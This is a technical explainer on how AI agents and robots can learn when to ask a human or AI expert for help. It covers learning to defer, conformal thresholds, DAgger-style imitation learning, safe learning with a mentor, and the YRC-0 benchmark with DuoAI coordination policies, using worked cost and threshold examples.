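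Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent answers in the small starting set can do disproportionate harm. They deliberately used a simple classifier so that deferring to an expert could improve accuracy. Deferring to a poor expert can reduce it. When each expert knew only two of the ten classes on CIFAR-10, the full system was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the model alone. The experiments show that a few answers can be enough when an expert's mistakes follow a simple pattern, but it is still unknown how many would be needed for a real person.

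### Setting the threshold for asking

Developers can also use records without any training. If an agent already produces a confidence score, a developer can use past cases to choose the score below which the agent asks for help. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for setting this threshold so that the agent succeeds at a chosen rate.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this method to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should ask which one to use. A language model writes four possible next actions, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. The robot keeps every option that scores above a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise,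 it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from about 400 recorded scenarios in which someone has marked the correct action. Suppose the developer wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time. The program takes the language model's confidence in the correct action in each scenario, sorts these numbers from highest to lowest, and uses the 341st as the threshold. About 85% of the correct actions scored at least that much. If the threshold is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and everything else less than 0.2, both bowls stay on the list and the robot asks.

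For a new scenario of the same kind, the list then has at least an 85% chance of including the correct action. If the person always picks that action and the robot can carry it out, the robot succeeds at least that often. This probability is an average over all the sets of 400 scenarios the developer might have collected. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter so that the 85% minimum holds with 99% probability for the set they have.

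A task with several steps needs an adjustment because what the robot does at one step affects what it faces at the next. Ren and colleagues treat each whole task as one example and score it by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct action at any step.

The guarantee holds even when the model's confidence scores are poor, but the system then asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on its list, the system still met its target success rate of 85%. It asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model.

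An agent that scores well may still ask for help often. In a food-sorting test with a real robot arm and a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. But marking 400 multi-step examples takes about four hours, which costs $200 at $50 an hour, compared with $41,700 for the live training in the earlier example.

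The guarantee requires the recorded and new scenarios to come from the same distribution, so it does not apply under distribution shift. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 0.2 in one kitchen, but in another kitchen 40% of the correct actions score below 0.2. The list then omits the correct action 40% of the time, so the success rate is at most 60% instead of 85%. The developer cannot detect this drop from the calculation. If the only action left on the list is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking for help.

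If the developer knew how common each kind of scenario was in the new kitchen, they could correct for the difference by weighting the old examples to match. But weighting can't make up for kinds of scenario that are missing from the archive. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up to Ren and colleagues' planner, improves the confidence scores by also estimating whether an action is feasible. That can reduce unnecessary questions, but a threshold set using examples from the old kitchen may still be wrong for the new one.

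*Towards Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, 2026) addresses shift in cloning. The method uses records from one setting to train the agent for the worst change in the environment's behaviour, such as in friction or mass, within a chosen range. It performed well in robot simulations. The agent's actions become more robust, but the agent doesn't learn when to ask for help, and the developer has to decide in advance how large a change to prepare for.

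### What the records leave out

Good experts avoid trouble, so their records contain few examples of getting out of it. If a skilled operator never drives a delivery robot into a ditch, the log won't show how to get out of one. Foster and colleagues construct an extreme case with two possible experts, who would behave differently in one state but never go there. A learner with only their records can't use that state to tell them apart, but one that deliberately goes there and asks a live expert finds out almost immediately which of the two it is learning from.

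Recording a wider range of situations would help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. A developer can arrange this by slightly disturbing the robot while the expert controls it, so that the expert has to correct it. This has to be done during recording, so it can't be applied to an existing archive.

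When an operator takes over at a busy crossing and the robot gets across, the log also doesn't show whether the robot would have managed alone. Suppose operators handled 200 crossings and succeeded at 90% of them, while the robot handled 800 alone and succeeded at 95%. The robot's higher rate doesn't mean it is better, because the monitoring system probably gave the operators the hardest crossings. The robot might have succeeded at only half of those if it had tried them alone.

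A developer can run a new model on an X-ray that a radiologist read years ago and compare both answers with the confirmed diagnosis, which is the same whoever reads the image. At a crossing, though, what happens next depends on whether the agent or the expert is in control. The deferral loss is therefore hard to apply to agents that act step by step, because their logs contain only the outcome of the choice that was made.

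A company could plan its logs for this by having the robot go ahead alone at a random 5% of the crossings where it would normally call for help. Each attempt could then count 20 times in the estimate. But 200 such crossings would yield only about ten attempts, too few for a reliable answer, and each would run the risk that the operators are there to prevent.

A simulator offers a safer way to collect half of the missing data. The developer can put the robot back at each recorded crossing and let it try alone as often as necessary. The other half, how an operator would have handled the crossings that the robot took alone, still requires an operator or a convincing substitute.

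## Can a live expert be asked far fewer questions?

An operator on call during training can supply the data that logs and simulators leave out, but the main objection is the price. In the earlier example, 100,000 training questions cost $41,700. If 5,000 well-chosen questions taught the agent as much, they would cost about $2,100, and most developers would have little reason to train without the expert.

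### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

The best-known way to train with a live expert is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It has four steps:

1. The expert does the task a few times, and the developer trains a first policy to copy these records.
2. The learner does the task with that policy. The expert then labels every state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
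3. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3, then keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the robot drives into a ditch, the expert's labels now show how to get out. An early, poor policy may reach states that a better one never would. The developer can therefore let the expert choose some of the actions at first and a smaller share each round. But Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control after the first round often worked best.

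The error bound changes because the developer now measures errors in the states that the learner itself reaches. Let e be the learner's error rate there. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then, over an episode of T steps,

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + u × T × e.

To see why, suppose the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert does the rest. The cost goes from the expert's at k = 0 to the learner's at k = T. Raising k by one changes who acts at a single step, which changes the cost only if the two disagree there, and then raises it by at most u. There are T such changes, and the chance of disagreement averages e, so the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTe.

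With T = 100 steps, a 1% error rate and an expert who can repair any mistake with a loss of u = 5, the learner loses at most 5. The quadratic bound for cloning was 100. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u is about as large as T, so the new bound is quadratic too.

DAgger can still require many expert answers despite its linear bound. The theory requires at least on the order of u × T rounds, or 500 in this example. If the expert labelled one 100-step episode per round, that would take 50,000 answers.

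DAgger trains the learner to do the task. A developer could use the same loop to train a coordination policy by having the operator mark the states in which the robot should have called for help.

### Asking about one state at a time

Foster and colleagues also showed that no interactive method can beat cloning in general if the developer counts whole labelled episodes. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. In their method, Stagger, the learner runs an episode, picks one state from it at random, asks the expert about that state only, and updates its policy before the next episode. With N candidate policies and q queries, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

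u × T × (log N + 2 log(1/δ)) / q,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Take 1,000 candidates, δ = 5%, 100 steps worth up to one point each, and u = 5. After 10,000 queries, the learner is within 0.65 points of the expert. The same number of recorded states makes 100 episodes, for which the cloning formula guarantees only that the learner is within 85 points. Part of that gap comes from looser constants in the cloning formula. Without them, the advantage is roughly the maximum reward divided by u, which is 20 here. By this reckoning, a live answer could cost up to 20 times as much as a recorded one and still be better value.

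The advantage was much smaller in practice. Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated robots with 1,000-step episodes. On several of them, Stagger used half as many labelled states as cloning and performed as well or better. That saves money only if a live label costs less than about twice as much as a recorded one. The gains were smaller on the two easier robots.

Many developers already have some records, so Li and Zhang also propose a hybrid called Warm-Stagger. It first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with the records, then asks the expert about single states as before. They prove that the result is never much worse than using either source alone, although the guarantee for the records can be weaker by a factor of up to T.

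In some tasks, the combination does far better than either source alone. Li and Zhang construct a task that resembles driving along a cliff. On the edge, any wrong action sends the car off the cliff. Even correct driving occasionally takes the car onto a safe slope, from which the expert knows the way back. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where the car stays until the episode ends if the agent doesn't know what to do.

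The expert never visits the rest area, so a clone can't learn how to leave it. A learner that starts without records keeps falling off the cliff before it has asked about much of the road. The hybrid learns the edge from the records, reaches the rest area by mistake and asks what to do there. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, the hybrid needed far fewer labels than either of the other methods once it had 800 recorded labels. With only 200 recorded labels, it still had to learn much of the edge by asking.

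On the simulated robots, a hybrid with a suitable share of records also gave the best value when a live answer cost twice as much as a recorded one. The developer has to choose that share, and the best share varied by robot.

These guarantees don't count practice, and they assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state and that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) covers the case where no candidate does. Its bound has an extra term that no number of queries can remove: u × T times the lowest average rate at which any candidate disagrees with the expert.

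### Choosing which expert to ask

In learning to defer, the developer can ask fewer questions by skipping those whose answers would not change which expert gets a case. DeSalvo and colleagues' proposed method starts with a list of candidate routing rules, each of which assigns every case to one of several experts. The developer trains the classifier beforehand and counts it as one of the experts. The correct labels are already known, so the developer only needs to find out which experts get which examples right.

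For each training example, the algorithm picks one expert uniformly at random. It then compares the surviving rules' losses for sending the example to that expert, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of asking is the largest difference between any two rules' losses, so the algorithm doesn't ask if the rules all agree. After each round, it discards rules that have done worse than the best one by more than a certain margin, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

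This procedure asks more often about contentious examples, so the algorithm weights the answers to compensate. With three experts and a disagreement of 0.2, the chance of obtaining an answer is 1/3 × 0.2, or one in 15, so the answer counts 15 times.

DeSalvo and colleagues prove that when one rule on the list has zero loss (the *realizable* case), the expected number of queries grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples need only about twice as many queries. A sharper analysis in their appendix gives logarithmic growth. If even the best rule has some loss, the bound gains a term proportional to that loss and to the number of examples. The proof also assumes that at least one expert is right on every example and that the surviving rules' disagreements shrink quickly as the poor rules drop out.

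In tests on ten public datasets, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with 35–40% of the queries on datasets with two classes and under 30% on those with more. Each class had one synthetic expert, which was always right on that class and answered at random on the others.

Much of this saving comes from asking at most one expert per example. With two experts, that rule alone halves the number of queries, so an algorithm that used 35–40% of the standard number still asked an expert about 70–80% of the examples. With 26 experts, one question per example is less than 4% of the standard number. DeSalvo and colleagues compared their method only with asking every expert about every example, so their tests don't show how much the disagreement rule adds to picking one expert at random. A company with a single operator would have only the disagreement rule, so its saving would probably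 be smaller.

### Asking before an irreparable mistake

DAgger depends on the learner making mistakes that the expert can correct. This is fine in a simulator, but a robot that learns on real streets can't undo a collision. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that learns without a separate training phase and has to avoid irreparable errors from the start. The agent can ask a *mentor*, the paper's word for a live expert, what to do in the current state.

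They score the agent by its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. If s_t is the chance that its action at step t is safe, given that nothing has gone wrong before, the overall chance is the product

s_1 × s_2 × … × s_T.

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, while one that is 99.99% safe has a 90% chance. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. In most learning theory, only the average regret per step has to shrink towards zero, but here the total regret has to as well.

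The agent never observes these probabilities. It sees only what the mentor does, so it needs a reason to think that advice given in one state will also work in another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call *local generalization*. For any two states x and x′,

| safety in x of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Suppose L is 0.01 per centimetre and the mentor has told a robot to roll straight off a 5 cm kerb. If the robot does the same at a 6 cm kerb, its chance of a safe landing is at most one percentage point lower than if it did what the mentor would do there.

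This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks at a rate falling to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. In their proof, they divide the possible states into many small sections and choose the safe action in each one independently, so advice about one section reveals nothing about the others.

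For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with L = 1 and states spread evenly from 0 to 1. At least 90% of the sections get no query, and in those sections the agent is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action adds about a one in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 10,000.

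Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method, which proposes an action at each step. The agent asks the mentor unless the mentor chose that same action in an earlier query within a set distance of the current state. It also asks occasionally at random to update the learning method. Mistakes are rare because of the ordinary learning method, and the distance rule keeps each one small. The total regret and the rate of asking fall to zero as T grows.

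Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path. A robot that drives into a river therefore gets no credit for doing as well as anyone could from the riverbed. They prove that the total shortfall in reward and the number of queries both grow more slowly than T. If n numbers describe a state, both grow roughly as

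T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 32,000 queries, or 3% of the steps, when n = 1. The share rises to 53% when n = 10 and 93% when n = 100. With n = 10, a deployment would have to run about four million times as long to halve its rate of asking. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest starting from a set of recorded decisions, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space of states.

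The theorems have several other conditions. The mentor must follow a fixed policy and always answer, though the policy need not be the best possible. The agent must know the class that the policy belongs to, and it must see the full state. The class must also satisfy one of two technical conditions:

- It has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner.
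- It has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of states that policies in the class can label in every possible combination. In this case, the states must also not be too concentrated in any small region.

The agent must be able to measure exactly how far the current state is from earlier ones, which is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. It doesn't need to know L, but this requirement amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

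### Two methods for language models

When the expert is a larger language model, it can answer thousands of questions. In *EAPO*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance let a novice call such a model while the novice learns to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. Calling the expert is one more action the novice can take, and it can send up to three questions at once to copies of the expert.

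The novice gets less help as training goes on. At training step s, the program passes on each of the expert's answers with probability 1/s, so the novice gets every answer at step 1, a tenth of them at step 10 and 1% at step 100. However, the program drops answers only after the expert has produced them, so the developer still pays for them. Making the random choice before calling the expert would avoid that expense.

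Song and colleagues tested the novice, which had 7 billion parameters, without any expert on three sets of competition problems. It averaged 42.5 points out of 100 before training. Its score afterwards depended on which expert it had in training:

| Expert during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (reinforcement learning alone) | 59.2 |
| Copies of the novice | 58.9 |
| A different model of similar size (8 billion parameters) | 60.7 |
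| A larger model (14 billion) | 61.6 |
| A larger model (32 billion), one question at a time | 61.8 |
| The same model, up to three questions at once | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the best expert added about five points. Copies of the novice added nothing, which suggests that the expert has to know something the novice doesn't. The skills also carried over to seven benchmarks outside mathematics, where the average rose from 47.2 with reinforcement learning alone to 49.3.

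EAPO produces an agent that works alone, which makes sense if no expert will be available later. But because the expert's help fades during training, the agent also learns that asking rarely brings an answer. A developer who plans to keep an expert on call would still need to train a coordination policy.

The second method adapts DAgger to agents that repair software. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far a novice drifts from the expert it was trained to copy. They ran both repeatedly on ten problems and converted each run's text so far into a list of numbers that represents its content. The distance between novice and expert rose sharply between about the tenth and thirtieth turns, then kept growing.

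Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, gives two reasons why DAgger is awkward to use here. Asking the expert about each step separately means processing the whole conversation again every time. Isolated advice also doesn't produce a finished repair that the developer can test.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore use a single handover. The novice starts the task, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes it. In one run, the novice spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert found and fixed it. The developer keeps only runs whose repairs pass all the tests, and trains the novice only on the expert's turns.

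With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, a novice with 32 billion parameters initially solved 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%. Training on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete ones raised it to 39.0%, and 961 corrected runs with 2,000 complete ones to 40.0%. The relative improvement over cloning was 13% for this novice and 14% for one with 7 billion parameters.

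The results depended on carefully filtering the training data. When the 32-billion-parameter novice also trained on its own turns from the corrected runs, it solved only 31.8%, barely more than before training. Keeping runs that repeated the same action or kept reading files reduced the score from 40.0% to 36.4%, even though those runs had passed the tests. The method also loses DAgger's guarantee, because the expert's actions determine which states come next after the handover.

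Counting training runs also understates the cost, because the developer pays for the expert's failed attempts as well. In the main round of data collection, only 62.3% of the runs solved their problem.

The runs with random handovers could also help train a coordination policy, though Lauffer and colleagues used them only to improve the novice. Unlike ordinary logs, they record what happens when the expert takes over at a given turn, whether or not the novice seems to be in trouble. If the developer also let the novice finish alone from the same points, the policy could learn when asking helps by comparing success with and without the expert.

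### The expert's time and the next expert

Someone still has to be available throughout training. Stagger and budgeted deferral choose each question based on earlier answers, so the developer can't send all the questions at once. Suppose an operator answers 1,200 questions at 30 seconds each, and the developer updates the policy for five minutes after every answer. Answering takes 10 hours, but training takes 110. At $50 an hour, paying the operator for the waiting time too raises the cost from $500 to $5,500. Asking in larger groups would reduce the waiting, but the questions would be less well chosen. An AI expert costs nothing while it waits, so these methods are more attractive when the expert is a model.

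With fewer queries, the developer also needs fewer deployed tasks to recover the training cost, but only while the policy remains valid. A coordination policy learns the strengths of the expert who trained it. In DeSalvo and colleagues' tests with ten classes, a good routing rule sends each class to the one expert who always gets it right. If two of those experts swapped places, the rule would keep sending them the same classes, and each would be right only 10% of the time on those cases. The developer would have to question the experts again to discover the change.

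A change of environment causes a similar problem. DAgger's labels cover the states the learner reached during training, so a robot corrected in Seoul may need correcting again in a city with trams. The agent in Plaut and colleagues' theorems can adapt because it keeps asking for help after deployment. But it must recognise that a street with tram tracks is unfamiliar, and a mentor must be available to answer.

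## How can an agent prepare for an expert it has never met?

In YRC-0, the developer has neither the expert nor the tasks on which the agent will need help, so even a few live questions are impossible. Danesh and colleagues propose simulating the situation using only what the developer already has. A badly trained copy of the novice stands in for the agent in difficulty, and the novice itself stands in for the expert.

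### What the coordination policy can see

In YRC-0, the novice agent, π_n, does well on the training tasks, and the expert agent, π_e, does well on the test tasks. Both sets of tasks have the same states, actions and rewards, but episodes may start differently and the same action may have different effects. For example, a delivery robot might have the same controls and earn the same reward for arriving, but in the test tasks it starts from a different shop and its wheels slip on the streets.

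At each step t, the novice works out what it would do in the current state, s_t. This produces activity inside its neural network, written φ_t. The coordination policy μ uses the state and this activity to choose who acts, x_t, and that agent chooses the action, a_t:

x_t ~ μ(s_t, φ_t), where x_t is "novice" or "expert"
a_t ~ π_n(s_t) or π_e(s_t), depending on x_t.

The sign ~ means that the choice is drawn at random using the probabilities the policy assigns to each option. Since μ chooses at every step, it also determines when the novice takes back control. In most earlier systems, the agent could decide only when to hand over control.

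An agent can't inspect a human expert's reasoning or the internals of a model that a company sells through an API. The best rule in learning to defer compares the agent's chance of being wrong with the expert's, but an agent that has never met the expert can estimate only its own.

Practising on the training tasks doesn't help by itself, because the novice has already mastered them. Asking for help there lowers the reward and gains almost nothing, so a method that maximises reward will learn never to ask, even if the developer hires an expert for the purpose. Testing several policies under training conditions and keeping the best one, as developers normally do, doesn't solve this either. According to duo-ai's documentation, such a test is no guide when the agent will work in different conditions with a partner it has never had.

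### Reasons other than price

Danesh and colleagues emphasise the cost of expert help, but a developer may have other reasons to train without it. The expert may be unavailable during training, for example because a robot company hasn't yet hired operators for a new city. The agent could wait until deployment to learn when to ask, with the real expert and the real tasks, but that may be unsafe, since an agent finds out that it should have asked by not asking and failing. Certification may also forbid it, because a robot can't keep changing its software as it drives if inspectors have to approve each version.

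Training without an expert first can also make later training with one cheaper. Over 100,000 steps, a coordination policy that has already learned to ask for help on only 20% of steps would make 20,000 queries, while a randomly initialized policy that asks on half would make 50,000. At 30 seconds a query and $50 an hour, the pretrained policy would save $12,500, even if it is far from perfect.

### How the reward charges for help

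The coordination policy earns the task's reward minus a charge for each step on which the expert acts. Using square brackets as before, for 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, the reward at step t is

r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α × R̄ × [x_t = expert].

R(s_t, a_t) is the task's own reward. R̄ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks, calculated as its average total reward (or *return*) divided by its average episode length. The developer chooses α, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the penalty for using help.

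If the expert earns a return of 10 over 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, each expert step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so an episode with ten expert steps carries a penalty of 1. With α = 1, if the expert does the whole task, the penalty cancels the return and leaves the agent with about zero.

Dividing by the expert's average reward, R̄, makes α comparable between tasks with different scoring scales. This works only when R̄ is positive, because a negative value would turn the penalty into a bonus. A developer also can't calculate R̄ before meeting the expert. The duo-ai package lets the user set a base penalty per step instead.

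In money terms, α is the price of an expert step divided by the value that the expert produces per step. If a delivery is worth $10 and takes the expert 50 steps, each step is worth 20 cents. A 12-cent query to Fable 5.2 gives α = 0.6. A 42-cent query to the $50-an-hour expert gives α = 2.1, which is outside the range that Danesh and colleagues use. If one answer from that expert covered five steps, α would fall to 0.42.

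### One score for many prices

Because users will have different prices in mind, Danesh and colleagues evaluate each policy at several values of α. They plot its average reward against α and take the area under the curve. This table compares three invented policies on the 50-step task, for a novice that earns 4 by itself:

| Policy | Return before charges | Reward at α = 0 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1 | Area |
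|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the expert | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Never ask | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask on ten steps | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The policy that asks on ten steps has by far the largest area, but handing everything to the expert scores higher if α is below one eighth. The area gives every value of α equal weight, so a developer who knows α should look at the curve at that value. Selective asking can also beat never asking when α is beyond the range. At α = 2.1, the third policy would still score 4.8, compared with 4 for never asking.

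In the benchmark, Danesh and colleagues use six values of α and run 1,600 episodes at each. They draw 256 of those episodes at random for each α, compute the area, and repeat this 1,000 times. The average area is the policy's score, and the spread shows how much of a difference between two policies could be luck.

DuoAI's *Train a Coordination Policy* reports a run on a video game with α = 0.4. The trained policy used the expert on 18% of steps and earned 7.58 per episode before deductions for expert use and 7.07 after. Episodes lasted about 63 steps, so roughly 11 expert steps per episode reduced the reward by 0.51 in total. This run used the real expert in training, so it illustrates the reward formula but not YRC-0.

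### Charging for changes of control

A penalty per expert step is the same for ten consecutive steps as for ten scattered through the episode, though an operator would much prefer the consecutive steps because they involve fewer interruptions. The duo-ai package therefore offers a second penalty, β times the base penalty, each time control passes from one agent to the other. With a base penalty of 0.2 and both α and β at 0.5, ten consecutive expert steps in the middle of an episode add a penalty of 1 for the help and 0.2 for two changes of control. Ten isolated steps add the same 1 for the help but 2 for twenty changes.

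The package sets β to zero by default, and a developer who wants to change it should check the code first. DuoAI's *Source code for duo_ai.core.environment* runs many copies of the task in parallel and penalizes a change of control only if at least two copies change at the same step. This looks like a bug, and it means that the penalty would never apply when someone runs a single copy.

The package is also separate from the benchmark, although Khanh Nguyen worked on both. *DuoAI* (Nguyen, 2025) describes the package as inspired by YRC-Bench, not as an official continuation.

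### Rehearsing with a weakened novice

To choose between coordination policies, a developer would ideally run each one with the real novice and expert on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues replace all three with things that are available in training:

| | In use | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Test tasks | Training tasks |
| Agent that may need help | The novice | A weakened novice |
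| Expert | The real expert | The novice |

The novice can play the expert because it has mastered the training tasks, just as the real expert has mastered the test tasks. The role of the novice then needs an agent that does badly on the training tasks. To get one, the developer reruns the novice's training algorithm on only a limited number of tasks. The resulting *weakened novice* struggles on the full range of training tasks, much as the real novice is expected to struggle in new conditions.

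Most of the coordination policies that Danesh and colleagues tested this way have a simple form. The novice computes a confidence score at every step and asks for help if the score is below a threshold. The developer finds the threshold as follows:

1. Run the weakened novice alone on the training tasks and record its confidence score at every step. Danesh and colleagues used 64 episodes.
2. Sort the scores and take every tenth percentile, from 0 to 100, as a candidate threshold. A fifth of the scores are below the 20th percentile, for example.
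3. For each of the 11 candidates, run the weakened novice on the training tasks with the full novice as its expert, and charge for each expert step.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest average reward, and use it with the real novice and the real expert.

Suppose the weakened novice earns a return of 4 alone, the full novice earns 10 over 50 steps, and each expert step reduces the reward by 0.1. With the threshold at the 0th percentile, no recorded score is low enough to trigger a question, so the pair earns about 4. At the 100th, the agent asks at almost every step and the reward is about 5. If the 20th percentile is a score of 0.62, and that threshold leads to ten expert steps and a return of 9, the reward is 8. If the median leads to 25 expert steps and a return of 9.6, the reward is 7.1, so the developer keeps the threshold of 0.62.

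Nobody has to answer questions during this search. The simulator from the earlier example runs 1,000 steps a second, so with 256 episodes of 50 steps for each candidate, it would finish step 3 in under three minutes. Training the weakened novice takes longer but also needs only a computer.

The standard candidate thresholds are ten percentiles apart, which is coarse for an agent that rarely needs help. Baemin's robots cover 99.2% of their distance alone, and a threshold that produced so few interventions would probably lie between the 0th and 10th percentiles, where the standard list has no candidates. DuoAI's *Source code for duo_ai.algorithms.logit* accepts a different list, so a developer could easily add the 1st, 2nd and 5th percentiles.

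The rehearsal can also test policies that don't use a confidence score. The simplest asks for help at random, with a fixed probability that the developer chooses using the rehearsal. A more complex option is to train a neural network by reinforcement learning to decide when to ask. In an early version of their paper, from February 2025, Danesh and colleagues trained such networks only with the real expert on the test tasks, as a reference for what is achievable, and left training without that access to future work. DuoAI already has separate novice and expert settings for training and testing, so a developer could use the weakened novice as the training novice and the full novice as the training expert.

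### Measuring the novice's confidence

DuoAI's *Skyline* explains why a person can't reliably list the situations in which the agent should ask for help. Agents may not perceive the world as people do, so a scene that looks easy to a person can be hard for the agent, and vice versa. The confidence scores come from the novice itself.

In each state, the novice's network gives every available action a number called a *logit*, written z_i for action i. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

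p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …).

Four common scores use these numbers. *Maximum probability* is the probability of the likeliest action. *Margin* is the gap between the two highest probabilities. *Entropy* measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and has a minus sign in front here so that a higher score means more confidence. The *energy* score adds up the exponentials of the logits and takes the logarithm. The table applies them to a novice with three possible actions in three invented states:

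| Score | Formula | State A: logits 6, 3, 1 | State B: logits 3, 0, −2 | State C: logits 6, 5.8, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | largest p_i | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Margin | largest p_i − second largest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Negative entropy | sum of p_i × ln p_i | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.71 |
| Energy | ln of the sum of exp(z_i) | 6.05 | 3.05 | 6.60 |

With a maximum-probability threshold of 0.62, the agent would ask for help only in state C. With an energy threshold of 4, it would ask only in state B. When the agent asks for help therefore depends on the choice of score as well as the threshold.

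All three of state B's logits are lower than state A's by the same amount. Softmax ignores such a shift, so the two states have the same probabilities, but their energy scores differ. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this sensitivity makes energy better than softmax probability at spotting unfamiliar inputs. In their example, an image classifier gives a maximum probability of 1.0 to a familiar kind of image and 0.99 to an image from a dataset it wasn't trained on. The energies are much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. The paper defines energy with the opposite sign to the score used here, so the corresponding confidence scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

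An agent's logits may not behave in the same way. Raising every logit in a state by the same amount leaves the novice's behaviour unchanged, so ordinary training does not directly push the overall level to be high in familiar states and low in strange ones. Whether the level follows this pattern needs to be tested for each novice.

Low scores can also occur when the novice doesn't need an operator's help. In state C, the three probability-based scores are at their lowest, but the novice might just be choosing between passing a parked van on the left and on the right, both of which are safe. The rehearsal partly guards against this, because a threshold that triggers many useless questions earns less reward.

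All of these scores measure confidence, so the agent should ask for help when the score is *below* the threshold, as in DuoAI's *Logit Algorithms*. If a developer reversed the inequality, the agent would call the expert only when its confidence was high.

### Detecting unfamiliar states directly

Danesh and colleagues also tested Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), a detector that looks for unfamiliar states without measuring how sure the novice is of its action. The method comes from *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018). It trains a separate neural network to turn each state into a point, pulling the points for ordinary states into as small a sphere as possible so that unusual states should land outside it. If the centre is at (1, 2), a state that lands at (1.1, 2.2) has a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 from the centre. A state at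 (2, 4) has a squared distance of 1 + 4 = 5 and is a candidate for help.

The detector needs only examples of ordinary states, which the novice can collect by practising. Danesh and colleagues gave it the novice's observations, network activity and action probabilities, alone and in every combination, for seven versions in all. They chose the threshold by much the same search over percentiles.

The sign needs checking here too, because distance measures unfamiliarity, so the agent should ask when the distance is high. Bodziony's implementation in PyOD, a package of such detectors, gives unusual inputs larger scores. But in DuoAI's *Source code for duo_ai.policies.pyod*, the agent asks when the score is below the threshold. Together, these would make the agent ask about the most familiar states. DuoAI may have corrected for this elsewhere, since it uses its own modified copy of PyOD, according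 to its *PyOD (experimental)*. A developer should check the scores of a few ordinary states and a few strange ones before relying on DuoAI's version.

### Does a weakened novice fail in the right way?

The method assumes that a badly trained agent on familiar tasks resembles a well-trained agent on unfamiliar ones, but the two may earn equally low rewards for different reasons. A weakened novice often fails because it hasn't learned what to do, in which case its probabilities are likely to be spread across several actions, while a fully trained novice can fail because it has learned a habit too well. For example, a robot that has always found the shop door on the left may head left with 95% confidence at a shop whose door is on the right. If most of the weakened novice's failures come with low confidence, a confidence threshold chosen from them won't catch the robot's mistake.

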